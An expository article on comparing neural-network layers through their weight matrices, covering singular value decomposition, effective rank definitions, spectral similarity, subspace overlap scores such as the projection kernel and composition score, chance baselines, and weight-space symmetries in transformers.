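# Spectral similarity and effective rank of weight matrices as measures of what neural-network layers share

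## What a weight matrix reads and writes, and what it means for layers to share

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer has one or more weight matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that change during training and stay fixed afterward. To apply a layer, the network multiplies these matrices with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers can calculate effective rank and spectral similarity from the matrices without running the network. Effective rank estimates how many separate directions a matrix substantially uses. Spectral similarity compares two matrices using the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts.

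Both measures raise the question of whether the weights alone can show which layers of a network work together. If they can, that would be very useful, because the calculation needs no test inputs and covers the whole model at once. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored about 630 million possible connections inside GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. However, the weights determine only what a network would do with a given input, not which inputs it will receive.

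### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. In GPT-2 small, that vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

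Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. A layer "reads" when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes" when it adds the product of an output matrix back to the stream. Because the stream is a sum, whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, and one can multiply an early layer's output matrix directly with the input matrix of a much later layer. Elhage and colleagues call this product "virtual weights". It gives the direct effect of the first layer's output on the second layer's input, however many layers lie between. (They set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer, most of which can be folded into the neighbouring matrices.) They also point out that the 768 individual entries are not special, because the model behaves the same if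 the stream and every matrix that touches it are rotated to match. The natural unit of analysis is therefore a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of entries.

Transformers alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel, 12 in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Each head has query, key, value and output matrices, but its effect on the stream depends only on two products of these. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. Both are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, so a single head uses only a small part of the stream, and two heads can easily use parts that don't overlap.

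The other kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. One matrix reads the stream into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron, and a second matrix writes the result back to the stream. Newer models such as Meta's Llama family have two reading matrices, called Gate and Up, and a writing matrix called Down. The nonlinear step limits what the weights alone can explain, because how strongly a neuron fires depends on the input.

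### Splitting a matrix into directions

The SVD writes a matrix W as a sum of simple maps:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The first term's output points along u₁, and its size is the amount of the incoming vector that lies along v₁ (a dot product) multiplied by σ₁. The other terms work the same way. The vectors v₁, v₂, … are the right singular vectors, or read directions, and u₁, u₂, … are the left singular vectors, or write directions. The numbers σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values, which give the strength of each term. They are never negative, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the spectrum. The write directions are at right angles to one another. The read directions are too, so an input exactly along v₁ produces output only from the first term. Every matrix of any shape has such a decomposition, and its rank is the number of non-zero singular values.

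The strengths are unique, but the directions are not quite. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) explains that flipping the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves the term unchanged, so a cosine of −1 between two singular vectors counts as perfect agreement and one takes absolute values. Equal strengths cause more trouble. If σ₃ and σ₄ are equal, any rotation of the two directions within their common plane gives an equally valid SVD, and if they are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights mixes the directions. Comparing the third direction in one matrix with the third in another can then give a low similarity even though the two planes are identical. The notation can also mislead, because the software used in *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) multiplies vectors from the other side, so its right singular vectors are the output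 side.

This literature uses singular vectors rather than eigenvectors because most weight matrices are not square. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue, so the input and output must have the same number of entries. The reading matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 rows and 768 columns, so it has no eigenvalues. The products WᵀW and WWᵀ are always square, though. W sends v₁ to σ₁u₁, and Wᵀ sends u₁ back to σ₁v₁, so WᵀW multiplies v₁ by σ₁². The read directions are therefore the eigenvectors of WᵀW, the write directions are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ, and the non-zero eigenvalues of both products are the squared singular values. *Diffract* (2026) describes work on "heavy-tailed" spectra that studies the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by a matrix dimension, which are the squared singular values rescaled.

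Even for a square matrix, the eigenvalues can all be 0 when the singular values are not. Let A be the 2-by-2 matrix with rows (0, 5) and (0, 0), which turns the vector (x, y) into (5y, 0). It reads the second axis and writes to the first at strength 5, so its singular values are 5 and 0. Both of its eigenvalues are 0 because A does not read the axis it writes to, so applying it twice gives zero.

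Eigenvalues are useful when a matrix's input and output coordinates mean the same thing. Elhage and colleagues studied one such case, the map from input tokens through an attention head's OV matrix to the model's output scores, which are over the same vocabulary. A positive eigenvalue of this map marks a group of tokens that together raise their own probability, which is a sign of copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues also warn that eigenvectors, unlike singular vectors, need not be perpendicular, so a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the score of a token it receives as input.

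### Three meanings of sharing

Researchers who say that two layers share something may mean any of three things. Write-to-read alignment means that the earlier layer writes to the directions the later one reads from, which affects whether information can pass from one to the other. Same-side similarity means that both layers read from the same directions, or both write to the same directions. Shared computation means that the two layers do the same work, or jointly carry out one function, on the data the network processes. The first two are properties of the weights, while shared computation also depends on the data.

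Two layers can have one of the two weight properties without the other. Suppose two successive layers both use the matrix A. Their spectra, read directions and write directions are identical, so same-side similarity is perfect. Yet the product AA is zero, so the second layer reads nothing that the first writes. If the second layer instead uses the matrix B, with rows (0, 0) and (5, 0), it reads the first axis and writes to the second. A and B have no leading direction in common on either side, but B reads everything that A writes. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (Jeong, Paeng and Suh, 2026) also distinguishes these two properties and observes that one can occur without the other.

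Same-side comparisons also need a common space. All layers of a transformer read from and write to one residual stream, so a direction in the stream means the same thing at every depth. The coordinates inside a layer are not shared in this way, because one can renumber an MLP's neurons, or rotate a head's 64 internal dimensions, without changing what the layer does to the stream. It therefore makes sense to compare reading matrices across layers by their read directions and writing matrices by their write directions. Jeong and colleagues found that neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B agree on exactly these sides, except that the value matrices agreed only weakly.

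Two layers can produce the same output on real data even though they read from different directions. For example, one layer might multiply the second entry of its input by 5 and another might multiply the third entry by 5, with both writing the result to the first entry. Their write directions agree, but their read directions are perpendicular, so a comparison of what they read would give a score of zero. If the second and third entries are equal in all the data, the two layers always produce the same output. Conversely, layers with matrices A and −A would be identical by the usual scores, because they have the same spectrum and, ignoring signs, the same read and write directions, but their outputs cancel when they receive the same input in a residual network.

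*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) describes one reason why layers' activations (the vectors they produce on real text) can resemble each other in practice even when their matrices do not. A residual layer outputs its input plus a change, so the input of one layer carries over into the input of the next.

Layers can also work together without being similar. In the induction circuit that Elhage and colleagues describe, an early head gives each token information about the one before it. A later head uses this to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The two heads perform one function together, but neither could replace the other. To detect such cooperation in the weights, one would look for write-to-read alignment, whereas same-side similarity is the natural way to look for redundant layers.

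Papers often move from one meaning of "share" to another, measuring weights and then drawing conclusions about behaviour. Min and Wang calculate how closely the columns of two weight matrices match and read a high score as "suggesting similar functional roles". Jeong and colleagues write that adjacent layers with similar principal directions "may perform similar transformations", though they leave open whether this makes a layer safe to remove. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, take a large overlap between one head's write directions and another's query directions to mean that the second head's query incorporates more of the first head's output. That holds only if the first head writes along those directions on the given input. These inferences are reasonable, but each is a hypothesis about behaviour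 that a calculation on weights cannot settle. Wang more carefully distinguishes the channels that weights permit from the signals that pass through them on a body of text, and checks the map of channels by disabling heads and observing which abilities the model loses.

### What "spectral similarity" compares

The term "spectral similarity" has no agreed definition. In one usage, it compares only singular values. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which aims to detect whether one language model derives from another, measures it by rescaling two lists of singular values and averaging their squared differences. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also use the term when singular values fall off at a similar rate, and treat the alignment of directions as a separate measure. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*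 (2026) goes further and reduces each layer's Gate matrix to a single number, its effective rank.

Other works also use "spectral" for comparisons of directions. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* lists cosines between singular vectors under spectral "similarity measures". *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, includes in its "spectral diagnostics" the angles between the leading read directions before and after fine-tuning, and the corresponding angles for the write directions.

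Nearly all of these studies compare whole models, or one model before and after further training. Singular values are practical for this because they can be plotted on one chart even when two models have different widths, whereas their singular vectors have different lengths and can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues found that the leading singular values of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of the same Alibaba model, decline at nearly the same rate. Telling apart models derived from the same base model required comparing the directions of their singular vectors.

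When comparing layers within one model, by contrast, we usually want to know about the directions. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) compares such layers by singular values alone. It takes the seven main matrices in each of the 16 layers of a small Llama model, keeps 16 singular values from each matrix, and sorts the resulting 112 lists into two clusters. Two matrices in the same cluster have singular values that fall off in a similar way, but we can't tell from this whether they read from or write to the same part of the residual stream. Any rotation of a matrix's read or write directions leaves every singular value unchanged, so two matrices can have identical spectra and opposite directions, as A and B above do.

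Effective rank has the same limitation because it depends only on the singular values. Two layers that each have an effective rank of 10 might rely on the same ten directions of the stream or on two sets of ten with none in common. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), which tracks covariance spectra during training, also has this limitation. It reports that groups of adjacent layers converged towards nearly identical curves, but leaves open for later study whether those layers do redundant work or occupy different subspaces. Measures based only on directions ignore how strong each direction is. The overlap score of Yamagiwa and colleagues gives each of a head's 64 directions equal weight, however small its singular value, whereas Wang's score weights every direction by its strength.

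## How effective rank and similarity between layers are calculated

The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every non-zero singular value as one full direction, however small it is. Training almost never brings a singular value to exactly zero, so a trained weight matrix usually has the highest rank its shape allows. Effective rank and related measures give weak directions less weight. They describe a single matrix, so comparing two layers requires separate measures, which use the read and write directions.

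### Effective rank from the entropy of the spectrum

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), proposed the measure for signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters until some matrix loses rank. Rank is a whole number, so it gives a numerical optimiser no slope to follow, and they wanted a smooth substitute. To calculate it, one divides each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares that add up to 1:

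p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_Q)

One then takes the Shannon entropy of these shares, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), and raises e to that power:

effective rank = exp(H)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, and ln k when k shares are equal and the rest are 0. Taking the exponential turns the entropy into a count, so a matrix with exactly k non-zero singular values, all equal, has an effective rank of k. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only if one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the ordinary rank only if all the non-zero singular values are equal. Transposing the matrix, multiplying it by a non-zero constant, or rotating its read or write directions leaves the effective rank unchanged.

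Their worked example is a 4-by-4 correlation matrix in which neighbouring variables have correlation ρ and opposite ones ρ². When ρ = 0, the rank and the effective rank are both 4. By their formula, the effective rank falls to about 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9, while the rank stays at 4 until ρ reaches 1.

Roy and Vetterli also interpret the effective rank by adapting a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. They consider R random vectors that vary independently along M perpendicular directions, with variance σ_k along the k-th. Multiplying one component from each vector, in every combination, gives M^R coefficients. For large R, one can drop all but K of them with vanishing error, and K^(1/R) approaches the effective rank. The effective rank is therefore the number of significant dimensions each vector has on average.

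This interpretation treats the singular values as variances, so it does not carry over directly to weight matrices. If a layer with weight matrix W receives random inputs that vary equally in all directions, its output has variance σ_k² along the k-th write direction. The number of significant dimensions in that output is the effective rank of WWᵀ, whose singular values are the squares of W's, and it can be much smaller than the effective rank of W.

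### One spectrum under several definitions

Effective rank can also be defined in other ways. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial on effective dimensionality, describes the general idea as replacing a set of correlated variables with an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions of equal variance. One such number is the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. An energy count is the smallest number of leading singular values whose squares make up at least a chosen percentage of the total. A threshold count is the number of singular values above a chosen fraction of the largest.

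The following table applies each definition to two matrices. The first has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. The second is 768 by 768, the size of an attention projection in GPT-2 small, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero. The results for the second matrix are approximate and follow from the quarter-circle law, which gives the distribution of singular values of a large random square matrix.

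| Definition | 10 and nine 1s | Random, 768 × 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 10 | 768 |
| Effective rank | 5.66 | 618 |
| Effective rank of WWᵀ | 1.59 | 466 |
| Participation ratio of squared values | 1.19 | 384 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 192 |
| Values holding 99% of the energy | 9 | 592 |
| Values holding 90% of the energy | 1 | 392 |
| Values above 5% of the largest | 10 | 719 |
| Values above 20% of the largest | 1 | 574 |

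For the first matrix, the singular values add up to 19, so the largest has a share of 10/19 and each of the others 1/19. The entropy is 1.733, which gives an effective rank of exp(1.733), or about 5.66. The squares add up to 109, so the stable rank is 109/100, or 1.09, and the participation ratio is 109²/10,009, or about 1.19. Reaching 99% of the energy (107.91) requires the largest value and eight of the others, while the largest alone exceeds 90%.

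These definitions give different results because they treat weak directions differently. Effective rank uses the singular values unsquared, so many tiny ones can add up. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and 990 of 0.01, which might be little more than noise, its first direction holds 99.9% of the energy and its stable rank is 1.001, yet its effective rank is about 62. Stable rank, by contrast, depends so heavily on the largest singular value that one unusually strong direction can bring it close to 1, even if hundreds of others are useful. Which measure is more informative depends on whether the network ever uses the weak directions when processing its inputs, which can't be determined from the singular values alone.

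Stable rank takes less computation than the entropy definition, which requires all the singular values. The blog post *Matrix Effective Rank* points out that the sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, so stable rank can be computed from the entries and the largest singular value alone.

### One name for different quantities

Recent papers use the name "effective rank" for several of the measures in this table. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) uses the entropy formula but reports the sum over four weight matrices of a transformer block. In the paper's small vision transformer, of width 192, each of those matrices has a rank of at most 192, so the total can reach 768. The paper also applies the formula to the covariance matrix of the block's output features. The singular values of a covariance matrix are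 variances, which are already squared, so the paper's weight ranks and feature ranks are on different scales.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (Manna, Snyder and Tabor, 2026) uses the same name, effective rank, for an energy count, the number of singular values that hold 99% of the energy. In its 12-layer language model, which has Meta's OPT architecture and a width of 768, the effective rank of the attention matrices fell from about 590–592 at the start of training to 550–575 after 30,000 steps. The starting value is almost exactly the 592 in the table for a random matrix, as one would expect before training, so the trained matrices are 3 to 7% below the random value. Comparing 592 with the full rank of 768 would wrongly suggest that the untrained matrices were already compressed.

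In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) cite Roy and Vetterli for effective rank, but they count the singular values above a threshold set relative to the largest one. They list the entropy of the singular values separately, as "transformation entropy", and do not take its exponential. For each layer, they run text through the model, collect the vectors before and after the layer, and fit the matrix that best maps the first set to the second. They calculate their measures on this fitted matrix, not on the layer's weights. A low value could therefore come from the text as much as from the layer, because inputs that vary in only a few directions show only how the layer maps those directions.

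One paper may therefore report an effective rank of 50 and another 500 only because they define it differently. Even within one definition, a threshold or energy count can jump when the cut-off moves slightly, as the first column shows between 90% and 99%.

### Why effective rank does not compare two layers

Effective rank ignores directions, so it cannot distinguish two layers that share a subspace from two that use different ones. For example, a projection keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and removes the rest. It has a singular value of 1 for each dimension of the subspace and 0 otherwise, so projections onto any two subspaces of the same dimension have the same effective rank.

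This example uses four perpendicular directions, a, b, c and d. The first matrix projects onto the plane of a and b. There are three cases for the second matrix: it projects onto the same plane, the plane of b and c, or the plane of c and d. Each matrix has an effective rank of 2 in all three cases. The next table also lists the effective rank of the two matrices stacked on top of each other, and the projection kernel, an overlap score defined below.

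| Second matrix keeps | Effective rank of each | Effective rank of the stack | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b and c | 2 | 2.96 | 1 |
| c and d | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Stacking works because a vector that enters the stack passes through both matrices, so the stack covers every direction that either one reads. (To compare write directions, place the matrices side by side instead.) In the middle case, the stack has singular values √2, 1 and 1. The shared direction counts once, and its larger singular value brings the effective rank slightly below 3.

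However, the effective rank of the stack depends on the relative size of the two matrices, which is a drawback in a measure of similarity. Multiplying the first projection by 100 in the last case lowers the effective rank from 4 to about 2.11, although neither plane changes. Comparing layers this way therefore requires bringing their weights to a common scale first.

Effective rank still matters to a comparison because it affects how much overlap to expect. Two 500-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream must share at least 232 dimensions, since 500 + 500 exceeds 768 by 232. Two 64-dimensional subspaces need not share any. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence of a special relationship when both layers use most of the stream.

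### Comparing the strongest directions

The simplest pairwise measure is the cosine between the leading singular vectors of two matrices. Jeong and colleagues calculate |cos(v₁, v₁′)| for each pair of neighbouring layers, where v₁ and v₁′ are the layers' leading read directions, and average the results across the network. Using u₁ and u₁′ instead gives the corresponding score for write directions. Both are same-side similarities. Write-to-read alignment is |cos(u₁, v₁′)|, with u₁ from the earlier layer and v₁′ from the later one.

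These scores use singular values only to decide which direction comes first. They give the same result whether the leading direction is 100 times stronger than the next or 1% stronger. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a version that compares all the directions and weights each by its share of the squared singular values:

Σ_k [σ_k² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)] · |cos(v_k, v_k′)|

The weights come from the earlier layer of each pair, so swapping the two layers can change the score. If the singular values are one 10 and nine 1s, the first direction has a weight of 100/109, or 0.92, and the score is close to the simple cosine. A flat spectrum gives all directions equal weight.

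The weighted score still matches directions by the order of their singular values, so it can still be misleading when those values are nearly equal. Suppose one layer has singular values 5 and 4.9 for input directions a and b, and the next layer has 4.9 and 5. Both the simple and the weighted scores are 0, although the two layers weight the plane containing a and b almost identically. One should therefore check the gaps between singular values before concluding from a low score that the layers differ.

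### Comparing whole subspaces

Principal angles avoid this problem because they compare subspaces without regard to the order of the directions inside them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between two new unit vectors, each perpendicular to the vector already chosen from its subspace, and so on until one subspace has no dimensions left. Two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 and only the second can be larger.

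We can compute the principal angles without searching for these vectors. Let U and U′ be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The singular values of UᵀU′ are the cosines of the principal angles.

The projection kernel is the sum of the squares of these cosines. For m-dimensional subspaces, it ranges from 0, when they are perpendicular, to m, when they are identical. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that it also equals ‖UᵀU′‖_F², where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Computing it therefore takes one matrix product. If both subspaces are spanned by directions from the same perpendicular set, the projection kernel is the number of directions chosen for both, as in the example with a, b, c and d.

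Different sets of principal angles can give the same total. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have a projection kernel of 1. So do two planes with both principal angles at 45°, since cos² 45° is one half, but these planes have no direction in common. The effective rank of the stacked projections differs between the two cases, at 2.96 for the first and 3.66 for the second. The principal angles show the difference more directly and are worth reporting alongside the total.

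An attention head's bottleneck limits each of its matrices to a small subspace of the residual stream, so one can compare everything the matrices read or write. Comparing an early head's output matrix with a later head's query, key or value matrix gives write-to-read alignment, and comparing two query matrices gives same-side similarity. A full-sized MLP matrix usually reads from the whole stream, so one has to keep only its leading directions, and the result depends on how many are kept.

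### Weighting overlap by strength

The composition score, which Yamagiwa and colleagues trace to Elhage and colleagues, uses the strengths as well as the directions. For an earlier matrix W and a later matrix W′ it is

‖W′W‖_F / (‖W′‖_F ‖W‖_F)

The product W′W is the direct path from the earlier component to the later one, and the denominator removes the overall size of the weights. For attention heads, W is the earlier head's OV matrix, and W′ depends on which effect on the later head is being measured. W′ is the later head's OV matrix for the effect on what it copies, its QK matrix for the effect on its keys, and its transposed QK matrix for the effect on its queries. The query score therefore also depends on the later head's key matrix, whereas the projection kernel uses only the output and query matrices.

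Expanding the formula with the SVD shows what the score responds to. Its square is

Σ_i Σ_j w_i′ w_j (v_i′ · u_j)²

where w_j is the share of the earlier matrix's squared singular values that belongs to direction j, and w_i′ is the same for the later matrix. The squared score is thus a weighted average of the squared cosines between everything the first matrix writes and everything the second reads. Two strong directions that line up can dominate it.

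Suppose both matrices again have a spectrum of one 10 and nine 1s. If the strongest write direction of the first matches the strongest read direction of the second and everything else is perpendicular, the composition score is 100/109, or 0.92, and the projection kernel is 1 out of 10. If the nine weak directions match and the strong ones match nothing, the composition score is 3/109, or 0.03, and the projection kernel is 9 out of 10. The two measures rank these pairs in opposite orders, and both rankings are valid because the first pair has a much stronger channel for inputs that use the leading direction, while the second has many more channels, all of them weak.

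The composition score also depends on how concentrated each spectrum is. Two identical projections onto 64 dimensions overlap completely, yet their composition score is only 1/8. For two matrices with the same spectrum, the highest possible score is 1 divided by the square root of the participation ratio of the squared singular values. Heads with a few dominant directions can therefore reach higher scores than heads that spread their strength evenly. Some of the difference between two composition scores may come from the heads' spectra rather than from how well the heads line up.

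Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the projection kernel is a special case of the composition score. Replacing both matrices with projections onto their subspaces sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Multiplying the resulting composition score by m and then squaring it gives the projection kernel. They prefer the projection kernel because it gives every direction equal weight. It also detected heads from a known circuit more accurately in most of their tests. However, equal weighting would be a poor choice where a matrix has many directions too weak to affect anything.

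### A graph of connected directions

All of these scores reduce a pair of layers to one number. Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, keep the individual connections instead. They build a graph in which each node, called a spectral neuron, is one term of a layer's SVD. Between one layer and the next, they calculate VᵀU, where U holds the write directions of the earlier layer and V holds the read directions of the later one. Each entry is the cosine between one write direction and one read direction, and its square is the strength of the edge between the two nodes.

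Singular values determine the order of the nodes but not the edges, so multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number leaves the graph unchanged. Meller and Berkouk use this order to find how many leading directions connect. They add up the squared entries in the top-left block of the matrix, which covers the first i read directions and the first j write directions. This sum is the projection kernel between the two sets of leading directions, extended to sets of different sizes. They subtract the total that random directions would give, ij/n in an n-dimensional space, and choose the i and j that maximize the excess. The cut-off therefore depends on the weights instead of being arbitrary.

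The weights of a convolutional layer, which applies small filters across an image, form a four-dimensional array. Meller and Berkouk flatten this array into a matrix before taking the SVD. Each connection between two nodes is then a small filter, and the edge strength is the sum of that filter's squared entries.

The graph leaves out the nonlinear function that acts between one layer's output and the next layer's weights in the networks Meller and Berkouk studied. They accept this as a rough linear approximation. The omission matters less in a transformer's residual stream, where only layer normalisation acts between the two.

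### What to expect by chance

Two random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so all of these measures have a chance level above zero. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Its average absolute value is therefore about √(2/(πd)), as Jeong and colleagues state. This average is 0.05 in a network of width 256 and 0.012 at width 4,096. About one random pair in 20 has an absolute cosine above 0.12 at width 256, or above 0.03 at width 4,096.

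The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, and the chance levels of the other measures follow from this. The projection kernel between two heads is the sum of 64 × 64 squared cosines between basis vectors, so its chance average in GPT-2 small is 64²/768, or 5.33. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive a formula for the spread, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. The squared composition score is a weighted average of squared cosines, so it also averages 1/d for random directions, and the score itself is about √(1/768), or 0.036.

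| Measure | Use of singular values | Range | Chance level at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of leading vectors | Only to choose the leading vector | 0 to 1 | 0.029 |
| Weighted cosine | Weights from the earlier layer | 0 to 1 | 0.029 |
| Projection kernel, 64 dimensions | None | 0 to 64 | 5.33 |
| Composition score | Weights from both layers | 0 to 1 | 0.036 |
| Edge in Meller and Berkouk's graph | Only to order the nodes | 0 to 1 | 0.0013 |

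A score can be far above chance and still small. At width 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. But only 1% of one vector's squared length (0.1 squared) lies along the other. A statistically significant score shows that training has related the two directions in some way, though the amount of information that can pass between them may still be small.

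When many pairs of directions are compared, some will look similar by chance. Meller and Berkouk draw an edge between two directions when their similarity exceeds a threshold based on the chi-squared distribution. In one example, with 40 neurons per layer, they set the threshold so that 15% of pairs would exceed it by chance. Two layers have 40 × 40 possible edges, so about 240 would appear even in a network with no structure. A single edge is therefore not evidence of a connection, although a concentration of strong edges among the leading directions can be.

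The projection kernel is less vulnerable because its spread is narrow. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head and a later-layer head, and if all of them were random, the highest score would be only about 5.75. But random directions may be the wrong baseline for trained weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that even pairings of value and output matrices, which came closest to the random prediction, had a noticeably different spread. They advise caution in using the formula as a significance test and suggest building a baseline from the model's own weights.

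### Orthogonal matrices and DOCS

Some researchers compare weights with measures designed for activations. Two common ones are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and linear centred kernel alignment (linear CKA). These measures normally compare matrices in which each row holds a network's response to one input. Min and Wang point out a problem with using them on weight matrices. The measures return the same value for every pair of square orthogonal matrices, meaning matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors.

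For linear CKA, one can see this from the formula:

‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Linear CKA gives a similarity of 1 for any two orthogonal n-by-n matrices X and Y. Without centering, it is the squared Frobenius norm of XᵀY divided by the product of the norms of XᵀX and YᵀY. XᵀY is also orthogonal, so each of its n columns has length 1 and its squared norm is n. XᵀX and YᵀY are both the identity, which has norm √n, so the ratio is n/n = 1. Linear CKA first subtracts the mean of each column, but the result is still 1. CCA can't distinguish these matrices either, because it compares the subspaces that their columns span, and the columns of any orthogonal n-by-n matrix span the whole n-dimensional space. All the principal angles are therefore 0. The same is true for all square matrices of full rank.

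The SVD does not help here either, because all the singular values of an n × n orthogonal matrix equal 1. Its effective rank is therefore n, and the choice of leading directions is arbitrary.

Min and Wang consider the problem important because orthogonal matrices are common when training starts, and trained weights may stay close to orthogonal. But the problem doesn't affect all weight matrices. Linear CKA can still distinguish between heads, because a head's 768-by-64 output matrix spans only a small part of the stream. If the columns of each matrix are perpendicular unit vectors, linear CKA without subtracting means equals the projection kernel divided by 64. Linear CKA also varies between full-sized matrices with uneven spectra, where it gives most of the weight to the strongest directions.

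Their alternative, DOCS (for "distribution of cosine similarity"), compares individual columns and uses no SVD, so it is not a spectral measure. Min and Wang arrange each weight matrix so that its columns correspond to meaningful units, such as the weights of one neuron. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Calculate the cosine between every column of X and every column of Y.
2. For each column of X, keep the largest absolute cosine with any column of Y, and do the same for each column of Y.
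3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maximum values, to each of the two lists, and take its location parameter, the value at which the fitted curve peaks.
4. Average the two location parameters.

Unlike linear CKA, DOCS can distinguish between orthogonal matrices. For example, let X be the 4-by-4 identity matrix and Y an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½. Every column of X has a cosine of ±½ with every column of Y, so DOCS is 0.5 for X and Y, but 1 for X and itself. Linear CKA is 1 in both cases. Min and Wang use the same construction in larger dimensions to prove that DOCS can be as low as 1/√m for two matrices with m perpendicular columns.

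DOCS keeps the best of many matches, so its chance level is higher than that of a single cosine and grows with the number of columns. For random matrices with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B's Up matrix, which has 14,336 neurons that each take 4,096 inputs, the location parameter would be about 0.06, five times the average for one random pair. DOCS also allows several neurons in one layer to match the same neuron in the other.

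Min and Wang used DOCS to show that neighbouring layers in open language models tend to have similar weights. DOCS compares individual neurons, so its results can differ from those of a subspace comparison. Two layers may read the same subspace through differently oriented neurons, which would give a high projection kernel and a low DOCS score. This difference is real for an MLP, but for the value and output matrices of an attention head it may reflect only the arbitrary choice of internal coordinates.

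## What theory says about alignment between layers

Many sets of weights give a network the same output for every input. If a similarity score differs between two such sets, it depends on which set training reached and can't be determined from what the network computes alone. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours weights in which neighbouring layers align.

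### Weights that change while the function stays the same

The simplest example is a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ leaves the function unchanged because the rotations cancel in the product. R rotates the write directions of W₁ and the read directions of W₂ together, so write-to-read alignment also stays the same. Same-side similarity can change because R rotates the read directions of W₂ but not those of W₁.

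Suppose W₁ and W₂ both multiply the first coordinate by 5 and leave the second unchanged. Their leading read directions match, so their same-side similarity is 1. W₂ also reads most strongly from the axis that W₁ writes to most strongly, so their write-to-read alignment is 1. After a 90° rotation of the hidden coordinates between the layers, W₁ reads most strongly from the first axis and writes to the second, while W₂ reads most strongly from the second and writes to the first. The network still multiplies the first coordinate by 25 and write-to-read alignment is still 1, but same-side similarity falls to 0.

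Any invertible matrix A can replace R, with A⁻¹ replacing Rᵀ, and this can also change write-to-read alignment. If A divides the first hidden coordinate by 10 in the same example, W₁ has strengths 0.5 and 1, and W₂ has strengths 50 and 1. W₁ then writes most strongly to the second axis, while W₂ still reads most strongly from the first, so their alignment is 0. The effective ranks, both 1.57 before, become 1.89 for W₁ and 1.10 for W₂.

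Attention heads have the same freedom, because replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A, leaves the QK matrix unchanged. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that every attention score stays exactly the same if the biases also change in the same way. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights does not restrict this freedom because it depends only on the scores, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out for rotations.

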